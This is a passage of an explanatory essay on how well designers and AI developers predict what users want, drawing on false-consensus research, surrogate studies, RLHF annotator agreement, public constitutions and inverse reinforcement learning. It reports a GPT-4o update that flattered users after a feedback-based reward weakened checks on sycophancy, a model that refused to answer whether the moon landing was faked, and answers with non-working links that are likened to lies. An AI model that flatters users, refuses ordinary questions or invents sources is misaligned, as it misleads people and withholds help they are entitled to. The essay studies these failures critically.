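In 1931, Katz and Allport noticed that the more students admitted to cheating in an exam, the more cheating they expected of other students. Ross, Greene and House (1977) named this pattern the false consensus effect. People who make a choice give higher estimates of how common it is than people who make the opposite choice. The effect is a difference between two groups' estimates, so it doesn't require anyone to think they are in the majority. For example, a tightrope walker may know that hardly anyone shares his hobby and still give a higher estimate than other people would.

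In the best known of their four studies, an experimenter asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Each student decided privately and then estimated how many others would agree. Sixty percent agreed. Those who agreed estimated 62% on average, which was about right, while those who refused estimated 33%, which was 27 points too low. Students split evenly over the "Repent" sign, but those who agreed estimated 63.5% and those who refused estimated 23.3%, so both groups were wrong.

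The effect was smaller for ordinary tastes. In another of the four studies, students who preferred brown bread to white estimated that 52.5% of college students did, while those who preferred white bread estimated 37.4%. But across five such preferences, including city or country life and Italian or French films, the average gap was only about 6 points, and it reversed very slightly for basketball versus football. The sandwich board result is therefore probably a poor guide to how much a designer's taste in screen layouts distorts her view of her users.

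Ross and colleagues also asked the students to judge the character of someone who had agreed to wear the sign and someone who had refused. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed than about the one who refused. A designer who likewise reads too much into choices unlike their own will see a user with unfamiliar wishes as eccentric and may dismiss a complaint that many others share.

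Part of the effect comes from how people read the question. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* found a larger effect when questions left more room for interpretation. Participants who made different choices tended to interpret the options differently. Two designers who disagree about whether passengers want a "friendly" chatbot may be picturing a short greeting and a stream of jokes. Another cause, identified in *Support Models of Social Projection* (2016), is that people underestimate the popularity of the options they like less when a question groups those options together. Listing them separately reduced projection substantially. Someone who loves window seats should therefore estimate demand for aisle seats and middle seats separately, rather than for "anything else".

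### When projection is a good bet

The psychologist Robyn Dawes reexamined the 1977 data and argued in 1989 that the students had been right to treat their own choices as evidence. He reasoned that a person's own choice is a sample of one from the population, so it gives some information about what others would choose. Krueger and Clement (1994) set out this reasoning in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, then challenged how people apply it.

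Suppose a student has no idea how many people would wear the sign, so that every share from 0 to 100% seems equally likely to her. Under Bayes's rule, her own decision should move her best estimate to two thirds if she agrees to wear it and to one third if she refuses. Two rational students who chose differently would then give estimates 33 points apart, compared with the 29-point gap in the sandwich-board study. The false consensus effect therefore doesn't show, by itself, that anyone reasoned badly.

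The justified gap shrinks quickly as other evidence comes in. If the student has also watched n randomly chosen people decide, it becomes

gap = 1/(n + 3),

which is about 8 points after ten people and 4 points after twenty. The Stanford students presumably knew something about one another, so 29 points was probably too much, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what they knew.

Whether projection helps a particular predictor depends on whether she is typical. Suppose 70% of users prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, and a designer predicts that each user wants what she wants. If she likes short answers she is right 70% of the time. If she likes long ones she is right 30% of the time, and tossing a coin would serve her better. A designer drawn at random from the same population is right

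0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the time. Projection works on average because most people are in the majority on most questions, but a designer can't tell by introspection whether she is.

Across several questions, most people agree with the majority more often than not. Krueger and Clement imagine four film actors, two liked by 70% of cinema-goers and two by only 30%. If liking one actor is unrelated to liking another, 65% of people have likes and dislikes that correlate positively with the actors' popularity, and only 8% have ones that correlate negatively. This result depends on the assumption that tastes are unrelated. A designer whose age, education and job set her apart from her users may well be in the minority on many questions at once, and then answering more questions does not make her preferences a better guide to theirs.

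In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, Hoch (1987) tested whether projecting their own attitudes onto others helps people predict them. He asked people to predict the attitudes of their spouse, their average graduate school peer or the average married American consumer, then calculated how much weight each person should have given to their own attitudes. About 65% would have been more accurate if they had projected more, because they were bad at finding and using other information about the people they were predicting. But the result varied sharply with the target. Of those predicting peers, 16% projected too much, compared with 24% of those predicting spouses and 63% of those predicting consumers. A designer of a mass-market product is usually in the same position as those predicting consumers.

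Krueger and Clement then showed that people keep projecting when they have better evidence. They asked 122 students whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality inventory, and later what percentage of people would agree. For each student, they measured the correlation between agreeing with a statement and overestimating its popularity. If people projected only as much as the evidence justified, this correlation would average zero. It averaged 0.16, modest but clearly above zero. Krueger and Clement warned some students about the bias beforehand and showed some the true percentage after every estimate, but neither measure reliably reduced it. In a further experiment, the bias persisted even when students had seen the unanimous answers of 20 randomly chosen people, where the formula above allows a gap of only about 4 points.

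Dawes and Hoch seem right that a person who knows nothing else about a group should use their own preferences to predict the group's. Krueger and Clement found that people in their experiments gave other information about the group too little weight. This finding is more worrying for designers, because they could usually get such information.

### Partners predicting food, films and kitchens

Couples should predict each other's preferences much better than strangers would, since they have had years to learn each other's tastes. *Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd, 2010) tested 58 couples on 40 dishes, 40 films and 38 kitchen designs. Each person rated every item from 1 ("don't like it at all") to 4 ("like it very much") and then predicted their partner's ratings. The researchers chose fairly uncommon items so that people could not rely on remembering what their partner had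 said about them. Only exact matches counted as correct. The figures below compare the partners' predictions with other ways of guessing the same ratings.

| Basis of the guess | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| The rating of an opposite-sex participant in the same age group | 30.5% |
| The partner's own rating (pure projection) | 34.5% |
| The most common rating among all participants | 39.9% |
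| The partner's prediction | 40.2% |
| The same person's rating 6 to 8 weeks later | 53.1% |

A stranger who had everyone's ratings could have matched the partners' accuracy by always guessing the most common rating. This comparison slightly favors the stranger, because the pool of ratings included the one being guessed. The partners overestimated their accuracy, believing they had got 61.7% right.

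Couples who had been together longer were less accurate. Younger couples, together for about two years on average, were right on 42.2% of items, while older couples, together for about 41 years, were right on 36.5%. When partners' tastes differed, older participants also projected their own more often, predicting their own rating 48% of the time, compared with 37% for younger participants. This doesn't prove that long relationships reduce accuracy, because the couples also differed in age and generation, and Scheibehenne and colleagues did not follow anyone over time. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity automatically produces accuracy.

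Partners predicted each other's preferences better on everyday matters, getting 45.8% of dishes right but only 33.1% of kitchens. Earlier research reviewed by Scheibehenne and colleagues found a similar pattern. In Hoch's data, spouses' predictions correlated at 0.51 with each other's actual attitudes, interests and purchases, but in another study they correlated at only 0.27 with each other's reactions to new product concepts. Predictions about the average American consumer were nearly useless, with a correlation of 0.08 in Hoch's data. The correlations were therefore lowest for new things and for strangers, and designers mostly predict how strangers will react to new things.

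### Relatives predicting treatment choices

The best-measured predictions of other people's preferences are about patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Doctors ask a surrogate, either someone the patient named or the next of kin, to decide for them. In many places the surrogate is supposed to choose the treatment the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. Researchers test how well surrogates do this by asking patients who can still answer about hypothetical cases, such as whether they would want a breathing machine after a severe stroke, and separately asking their surrogates to predict the answers.

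Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted the patients' preferences correctly 68% of the time. A stranger who always named the majority's choice would do as well wherever 70% of patients agree, so this figure does not show that the surrogates drew on knowledge of the individual patient.

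*I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, summarises later evidence that conversations between patients and relatives beforehand may not significantly improve surrogates' accuracy, and that surrogates chosen by the patient do no better than others. Discussion did appear to make surrogates less likely to say that they did not know what the patient wanted. If so, surrogates answered more often after these conversations but no more accurately, which is the same kind of overconfidence that the couples showed about kitchens.

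The kidney-disease trial *Nurse-led advance care planning with older people who have end-stage kidney disease* followed these conversations more closely, though with very few people. Only three of the ten surrogates who took a full part moved towards the patient's views on at least one question. Patients could express broad wishes, such as to continue dialysis or not to be kept alive in a vegetative state, but many could not say what they would want in specific hypothetical circumstances. This may be why talking helps so little, since a relative who remembers a broad wish perfectly still has to guess how it applies to a particular case.

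Doctors also misjudge patients' wishes. The review *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a trial that found substantial differences between what patients wanted and what their clinicians believed they wanted. In one group of seriously ill patients, a majority rated incontinence, or needing a breathing tube to live, as equal to or worse than death, which may surprise a healthy person. The review also reports a study in which patients' stated wishes agreed with the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. That figure doesn't measure prediction, because the patients had already said what they wanted, but it shows that a preference can be known to somebody and still not reach the decision.

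### What carries over to designers

These percentages do not apply directly to designers. A husband guessing his wife's opinion of a mushroom omelette and a daughter deciding about a ventilator face different questions from a designer, and both know the person concerned. But if people who share a home are right about as often as someone who names the most popular answer, a designer's unaided intuition about an individual user is unlikely to be right more often.

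Professional experience may not close the gap. In a contest published in 1991, 16 academics, 12 practitioners and 43 high-school students predicted the findings of 20 empirical studies of consumer behaviour. The practitioners were right on 58.2% of the hypotheses, the students on 56.6% and the academics on 51.3%, and no group did better than chance. They were predicting research results rather than their own customers' wishes, and 12 practitioners are not many. A designer who works with one group of users every day gets feedback that these experts lacked. (AI developers' own record is the subject of the next section.)

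Designers have a large advantage over relatives because they can collect data from many people. If a designer has seen the choices of 1,000 randomly chosen users, then under the formula above her own preference should move her estimate by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so she may as well ignore it. The couples study shows why she should not guess the popular answer instead of collecting data. When younger participants predicted the ratings of an average person of their partner's age and sex, they matched the most common rating on only 33.4% of items.

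The formula assumes a random sample, which designers often don't have. Twenty colleagues who try out a new feature are likely to share the designer's tastes for the same reasons she has them, so they are not equivalent to twenty users. Asking them may increase her confidence more than her accuracy. Even a good estimate of what most users want leaves her wrong about many individuals. In the couples study, the most common rating differed from 60% of people's answers. A later section discusses whether a statistical model can do better by using more information about each person.

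### How steady people's own answers are

Some of these errors reflect inconsistency in people's own ratings rather than poor prediction. Scheibehenne and colleagues invited their participants back after six to eight weeks, and the 100 who returned repeated their earlier ratings on only 53.1% of items. They repeated 59.3% of their strong preferences and 48.8% of their weak ones. Partners had correctly predicted 45.5% of the ratings that stayed the same and 34.0% of those that changed.

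An ideal predictor could still have done much better than the partners, because guessing a person's usual answer to each item can be right more often than she repeats her own answers. If her leanings are fixed and she repeats 53.1% of her answers, that predictor would be right on between 53% and 71% of items, depending on how likely she is to give each of the four ratings. The partners were right on only 40%, so unsteady answers explain only part of their errors. When preferences are weak, as some of the chatbot users' were in the three-day retest, there may be little to predict.

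People also have to predict their own choices when a researcher asks about a situation they are not in. Ross and colleagues described the sandwich-board request to some students in a story and made it for real to others. For the "Repent" sign, 51% of those who read the story said they would wear it, and 50% of those who were actually asked agreed. For "Eat at Joe's", the figures were 53% and 70%. The groups were small, so the gap for "Eat at Joe's" could be chance, but a survey based on the story would have understated real willingness by 17 points.

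Strong feelings make other people's preferences harder to predict. Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005) argue in *The illusion of courage in social predictions* that predicting someone in a different emotional state takes two steps. People first predict what they themselves would prefer in that state, then adjust for how the other person differs from them. If the first prediction is wrong, the adjustment starts from the wrong place. They find that people underestimate how much the fear of embarrassment affects others. Asking users directly removes the need for the second step but not the first. A passenger who fills in a survey at home about what she would want from an airline's chatbot after a cancelled flight still has to predict her own preferences in a different emotional state.

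## How closely do AI developers' assumptions match what users want?

AI developers can question thousands of people about what they want and watch many more use their products. To test directly how well developers use these opportunities, researchers could ask them to predict what their users want, and then ask the users. The main studies instead compare what developers value, choose or write into their guidelines with what other people value, choose or write.

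### Practitioners and the public

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues surveyed 743 people selected to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers and 175 people who work on AI. Removing everyone who failed more than one attention check left 516, 607 and 140. Each participant picked the five most important values for AI systems from a list of twelve.

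76% of the public put safety among their top five values, and over 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. Practitioners also gave lower ratings on average when participants rated how much seven of the values mattered in particular settings, especially for privacy, safety and performance.

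Part of the difference comes from who works in AI. Women and black respondents rated most values as more important than other respondents did, and both groups made up a smaller share of the practitioners than of the public. Jakesch and colleagues calculate that this underrepresentation explains about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. Practitioners were also twice as likely as the public to call themselves liberal (52% against 26%), which explains about 27% of the difference in their views of fairness. Hiring a more representative team would therefore probably close only a small part of either gap.

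The setting in which an AI system was used often affected ratings more than whether the raters were practitioners or members of the public. In the researchers' regression, the rated importance of fairness fell about three times as much from a bank's loan system to a streaming service's film recommendations as it did from the public to practitioners. Even exact knowledge of the public's average priorities could therefore leave a developer of a general-purpose assistant unsure how those priorities change from one use to the next.

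The groups were also closer when they had to choose between two values. Most people in all three groups put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and privacy ahead of performance and fairness. They disagreed mainly over fairness versus performance, on which the public split almost evenly.

Jakesch and colleagues asked practitioners what they valued themselves, so the survey doesn't measure how well practitioners understand the public. A practitioner who puts fairness first may still know that most people put safety first. The gaps between the two groups' answers show how wrong practitioners would be if they assumed everyone shared their priorities. Most of the practitioners (156 of 175) had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of people who build AI systems.

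### Researchers and annotators

RLHF allows a more concrete comparison because researchers can judge the same pairs of answers as the annotators they pay. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Agreement was 77.3% in a separate group whose judgements OpenAI did not use for training.

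OpenAI had selected the first group partly for agreeing with its own researchers, with 75% agreement as a rough minimum. Agreement between researchers and contractors chosen in this way says little about whether the researchers understand users, since OpenAI was less likely to hire contractors who saw things differently. (The screening does not explain why the contractors agreed with each other, because the second group had not gone through it.)

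Anthropic selected its crowdworkers for how well they wrote. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with these crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which the researchers call poor. If each answer in a pair was equally likely to win, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.26. Agreement was this low even though the researchers had already dropped the comparisons in which a crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. But the figure rests on about 320 examples, so sampling error alone could move it by around five points either way. The researchers also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

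Some of this disagreement is about how to weigh one quality against another. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that two crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for a single overall preference. When asked about helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% and 66.53% of the time, and they also agreed more with the researchers. People can agree on which answer is more helpful and which is safer but still disagree on which is better. A designer who only collects overall preferences can't tell whether people disagree about how to weigh these qualities or about what counts as helpful.

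Designers are sometimes right when annotators disagree with them. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Its researchers regarded such links as a simple kind of lie, and a user who clicked on one would presumably agree with the researchers.

Annotators also have to guess what users want. OpenAI's contractors had to infer what other people meant by their prompts, and they marked about 8% of the prompts used for the reward model as ambiguous. Their judgements also depended on OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions about hard cases. High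 agreement between researchers and annotators may therefore mainly show that the researchers explained clearly what they wanted.

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic has also compared its written principles with principles from outside the company. It trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, which fine-tunes a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) invited 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

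Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles could not meet (such as that the AI should report illegal activity), which left 275. They sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement that appealed to 90% of one group and 80% of the other scored

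0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72,

just below the cut-off of 0.723. This method favours statements that both groups accept over those that one group loves and the other dislikes.

Huang and colleagues found that the public's constitution shared roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It was also more likely than Anthropic's to describe what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

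The public might have accepted many of Anthropic's principles without thinking to propose them, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about half of what people want. The researchers also set the cut-off so that both constitutions would contain 95 ideas, and a lower cut-off would have let in more of the public's statements. Having the participants vote on every principle in Anthropic's constitution would have been a better test. The researchers did something like this on a small scale, since seven of the 21 statements they supplied to start the voting drew directly on Anthropic's principles.

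The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored about the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. So replacing half the concepts made little difference to how much raters liked the answers, at least in ordinary conversations.

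The choice of constitution made more difference to answers on some contested questions. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer, while the model with the public's principles explained at length why scientists think it was real. The public's principles led to a more useful answer in this case, and Anthropic seems to have been more cautious than people wanted.

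Huang and colleagues also gave both models a survey of political opinions. The model with the public's constitution gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions across the political spectrum. They think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial assistant, which wouldn't answer an opinion poll as they would. A designer who tried to please the public by copying its political views would therefore have misread what it wanted from a chatbot.

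### OpenAI's 80% agreement

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the company's written rules with people's judgements of actual answers. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with around a third in the United States. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers, and ranked four answers to each prompt. OpenAI had generated three of these to represent different opinions about the best reply, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

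OpenAI instructed GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, to rank the same answers by the rules in the company's Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

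This result is encouraging for users. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, guessing would have scored 50%. But the result doesn't cleanly test whether the people who wrote the Model Spec foresaw what others want.

The biggest problem is that OpenAI had previously trained the ranker on data related to human preferences, which it acknowledges probably affects how the ranker interprets the rules. Many of the rules are open to interpretation. For example, one requires the model to fulfil requests from any point on the spectrum of opinion, which is compatible with several rankings of the same four answers. Where the rules allow more than one ranking, the ranker may rely on what it has learned about people's preferences, and the resulting agreement would be wrongly attributed to the Spec. OpenAI could separate the two influences by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec, or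 with a deliberately different one. If agreement stayed close to 80%, the Spec would explain little of it.

OpenAI also chose the prompts and generated the four answers to each, so participants could not reveal a wish that no prompt raised or a preference for a kind of answer they weren't shown. But OpenAI picked subjects people were likely to disagree about, and agreement might have been higher on ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a cover letter. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

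OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published six months earlier, reports that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had already led to some changes in the Spec. Asking people and then revising the rules is a sensible way to serve them, but a later match between the rules and people's views is partly a result of that consultation, not just of accurate prediction.

The remaining 20% is also difficult to interpret. Part of it may come from participants disagreeing with one another, which no single set of rules can eliminate. Some of it is deliberate. OpenAI considered whether a permissive rule would help someone spread political propaganda on a large scale, and what a rule allowing erotica would mean for children. Participants judged one conversation at a time and didn't have to consider these things. A company can know what people want and decide not to provide it, and the level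 of agreement alone doesn't show whether a gap comes from such a decision or from a mistake.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, put off others and rejected the rest. To find possible changes, it had a researcher read the participants' rankings and reasons and propose changes. It also had a reasoning model propose changes and keep those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. The researcher noticed that people would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation, but the automated method missed this. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, so it doesn't know whether they would have recognised them as their own views. Because the automated method selected changes for how well they fit these rankings, any improvement would need to be confirmed with new people.

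### Predicting one person and predicting the crowd

The participants in OpenAI's survey also gave reasons, which *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turns into a dataset of criteria for a good answer to each prompt. After ranking the four answers, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from -10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could write and rate more. The researchers removed unusable entries, leaving 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

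The participants' criteria show how hard it would be to write one rule that pleases everyone. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted an answer limited to economics, without moral or religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context or point out the drawbacks for women.

Hitzig and colleagues released two versions of the data. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, and the core version keeps up to four popular and compatible ones for each prompt. To score an answer with the full version, they add up the weights of the criteria it meets and divide by the highest achievable score. Each criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with an average rating of 6 has a weight of 12 if 16 people rated it, and 6 if only the person who wrote it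 did. With the core version, the score is the share of criteria that the answer meets.

To test the scores, the researchers recruited 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. For prompts drawn from a set of 140, participants ranked an answer from the original survey and two rewrites of it. People preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual choices. The researchers then averaged everyone's rankings into one order for each prompt. The full scores matched this order for 75% of pairs of answers, and the core scores for 76%.

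The second result is better because averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals (what else it removes is the subject of a later section). Suppose 72% of people prefer one answer in every pair, and the scores identify that answer in 75% of pairs. They then match

0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 61%

of individual choices. The scores are equally good in both calculations. But in the first one, every person who disagrees with the majority counts against them whenever they get the majority right. For a company choosing one default for everybody, 75% is the relevant figure. For a user who wants to know whether the assistant will suit her, it is the one a little over 60%.

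A similar difference appears in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions. Its researchers had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 answers, with about five ratings per answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the workers' average rating at 0.583, while individual workers agreed with the average of the other workers at 0.320. When the researchers reviewed cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3. They suggest that the workers lacked knowledge or time. Another possible explanation is that researchers who write a model's instructions for judging answers find its judgements more natural than a stranger's.

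CoVal's higher figure may also be partly due to how Hitzig and colleagues made the new answers. They took the crowd's favourite answer from the original survey and had a language model rewrite it twice, once to meet more of the criteria and once only to make it clearer and more helpful. So one of the three answers was written to score well, and people may have liked it for the extra content. On the four original answers, the full scores matched the crowd's order in only 61% of pairs, although the same people had rated the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two results are hard to compare, because the original answers differed more from one another.

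That 61% is lower than the roughly 80% that OpenAI reports for its Model Spec ranker on the same survey. A simple explanation is that people leave a lot out when they write down what they want, and a ranker trained on human preferences can supply some of it. Because the two figures may have been calculated differently, the gap doesn't establish that OpenAI's rules describe people's wishes better than people's own criteria do.

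The criteria also reveal shortfalls that rankings hide. When people rank four answers, the top one may still lack something they wanted. Hitzig and colleagues scored several models from the GPT-5 family and found that they generally met about two of the four core criteria. In one prompt, a parent needed help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One criterion called for at least three ways to start the conversation and a short script, and another called for encouragement to express unconditional love. The chat version of GPT-5 gave sensible advice but met neither criterion, while the version that reasons before answering met both. If all four answers had omitted the script, ranking them would not have shown that people wanted one.

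### Two misjudgements about GPT-4o

Surveys with invented prompts can miss problems that appear when people use a product for weeks. On 25 April 2025 (the date in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*), OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o meant to make ChatGPT's personality feel more intuitive. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update the following week.

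OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a more detailed account from OpenAI. The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

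OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* reports that, before the launch, the company's automated evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests (which give different versions of a product to different people) seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's central mistake was that it trusted its automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions.

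The episode complicates the advice that designers should collect data rather than trust their intuition, because OpenAI collected a great deal of data and a few testers' intuitions turned out to be more accurate. But we know about their doubts only because the launch went wrong. Testers may feel that many updates are slightly off, including ones that users go on to like, and OpenAI doesn't report how often that happens. It is clearer that the company measured whether people liked individual answers and took this as evidence that they would be happy with the assistant. These are different preferences. A person may enjoy hearing that her business plan is brilliant and still want an adviser who would tell her if it wasn't.

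After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, have more users test models before launch and let people choose between several default personalities. It said a single default could not capture every preference among the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. This seems right, but differences between users do not fully explain what went wrong with the update, since many people who enjoy flattery in the moment would not choose a flatterer as an adviser.

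In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users liked at first but that served them badly. It misjudged their feelings about the model again in August, when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and then brought it back after users objected. Some of them valued it more than OpenAI had expected. Comparisons between answers would have been a poor way to foresee this, because they show which of two replies someone prefers, but not how much they would mind losing an assistant they are used to. A new model could win most comparisons with the old one and still disappoint people who had built habits around it.

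### Operators

Operators' preferences matter a great deal. In its February 2025 announcement, OpenAI gave its own rules the most authority, followed by the instructions of developers who build products on its models, and then those of users. These developers can override most of the Model Spec's guidelines. But none of the surveys above asked operators, as a group, what they want or how well the defaults suit them.

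The InstructGPT project comes closest to showing what operators wanted, because most of the prompts for its reward model came from OpenAI's customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the result as implicitly aligning the model to what customers, and in some cases their end users, think is valuable. The two can conflict when, for example, a customer wants a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want.

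These prompts are weak evidence of what operators in general wanted, even in 2022. They came from a web page where customers could try out the models, not from finished products. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's employees, so the group over-represented people the company already knew.

The annotators could not tell what an operator would want, because they didn't see where an answer would appear. Insulting text is harmful in a customer service chatbot, but useful as examples to an operator training a filter to detect insults. OpenAI first asked its contractors to mark answers as potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how customers would use them. It then asked whether an answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. That is a reasonable default for an airline, but it would mislead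 the designer about what the operator building the filter wants.

Operators know their own setting better than the designer does, but they also have to guess what their users want. If an airline tells its chatbot to be brief because it believes stranded passengers are in a hurry, the designer cannot easily tell whether this belief is correct. A model that follows the instruction does what the airline wants but may still fail the passengers. Ratings from annotators who see only the prompt and the answer would not reveal such a mistake. To find it, someone would have to ask the airline and its passengers separately and compare their answers.

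## What happens when the designer misunderstands how people choose?

A passenger who always books a window seat probably likes window seats, but she may be taking whichever seat the website highlights or leaving the aisle for her husband. To tell these cases apart, a designer relies on a model of how people choose, which can be wrong even if her booking records are perfect.

Reward inference means working out people's preferences from their behaviour. When the behaviour is a series of actions, such as driving to work or playing a game, this is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function that awards points for outcomes and searches for behaviour that earns many points. The inverse method searches for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. RLHF also infers rewards, using people's choices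 between answers.

Most methods for the inverse problem use one of three choice models, which Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out. The simplest is optimality, on which the person always takes the best available action. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action).

An option's value includes all the rewards that follow, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β = 1, the model is the Bradley-Terry formula. The third model, maximal causal entropy, describes a person who maximises her reward plus a bonus for varying her actions. None of the three models accounts for systematic errors such as procrastination or overconfidence.

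### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a designer could infer about a person's preferences without assuming anything about how rational the person is. They supposed that the designer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They split any explanation of her behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes any biases she has. To learn her preferences, the designer has to find the right pair.

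At least three pairs fit the passenger in the window seat:

- She is rational and likes window seats.
- She is perfectly anti-rational, so she always picks what she likes least, and she hates window seats.
- She wants nothing at all and picks window seats by reflex.

A longer record of bookings would fit all three equally well. Asking her would not help, because her answer is more behaviour, and the anti-rational passenger would say whatever got her the seat she hates. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour.

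This matters to anyone who wants to act on the passenger's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues on how far an assistant falls short of the best it could have done. Whatever the assistant does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible one under some reward function that fits the passenger's behaviour.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any correct explanation already contains the person's behaviour, since applying the planner to the reward function yields it. A few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the three explanations above. For the rational passenger, for example, the code awards one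 point for whatever she does in each situation and none for anything else. Each of the three is therefore almost as short as the shortest possible explanation. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes very little code, so an explanation with exactly the opposite preferences is about as simple as the true one.

These proofs hold for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express such operations briefly. Some restriction is necessary, because someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation of a human being is far more complex than the three degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how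 much they would pay for goods, with an apparently larger effect for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include countless details like this. The conjecture is plausible, but even if it is false, the designer still can't use simplicity to determine whether a person likes or hates window seats.

People nevertheless interpret one another's behaviour all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them would let a designer infer the rest from data.

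This reply seems right for the extreme cases. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that people choose what they like more often than what they dislike, and that assumption rules out the anti-rational passenger and the one who acts by reflex. But ordinary assumptions may not settle the cases that designers argue about. Suppose someone opens an app forty times a day and says she wishes she didn't. One designer treats the openings as her preference and the wish as mere talk, while another treats the wish as her preference and the openings as a habit. Both think she is mostly rational, and seeing her open the app another forty times tomorrow would not show which designer is right.

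### A short-sighted person taken for a rational one

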